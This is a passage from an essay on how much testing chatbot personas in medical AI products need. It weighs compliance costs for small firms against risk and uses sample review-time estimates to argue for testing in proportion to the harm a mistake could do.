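Weeks of testing can seem out of proportion for a persona that takes a minute to write, and small companies have the most reason to object. At the FDA meeting, the head of CooperSoft, a digital health company, described the regulatory and financial hurdles that such firms face. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, warns that badly designed rules could discourage investment and keep useful tools from patients. Delay can also harm patients who would otherwise get no advice.

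The length of a prompt, however, does not reliably predict how much harm it can do. In a simulation by Bai and colleagues, a description of the chair's personality changed how often a medical panel chose immediate surgery, and a company may use the same line in a product with a million users.

Much of the test plan also takes little time. Running 870 cases twice produces 1,740 answers, which software can collect in a few hours. Human review takes longer. If a clinician needs ten minutes to read each of 300 conversations, the review takes 50 hours, which is a lot for a volunteer project but little for a hospital service that will advise thousands of people.

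The effort should therefore depend on how bad a mistake would be, how many people it could reach and whether someone would catch it. The FDA paper takes a similar approach, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports rating risk by how independently a device acts and how serious its errors could be. If a teacher gives a chatbot the role of a cheerful quiz host and reads every question before the class sees it, it might be enough to test the chatbot on fifty questions with and without the role and run a few full conversations. The nurse chatbot needs all ten steps, because a patient may act on a wrong answer before anyone else sees it.

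Innolitics would instead cut costs by requiring less evidence before release and more monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before release captures only one version of a model, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. This is reasonable for errors that people can notice and correct, but if a model missed strokes, the first patients would be harmed before monitoring revealed the problem. A company that can't afford to test its persona can more cheaply delete the persona line from the prompt and spend the money on testing the rest of the product.
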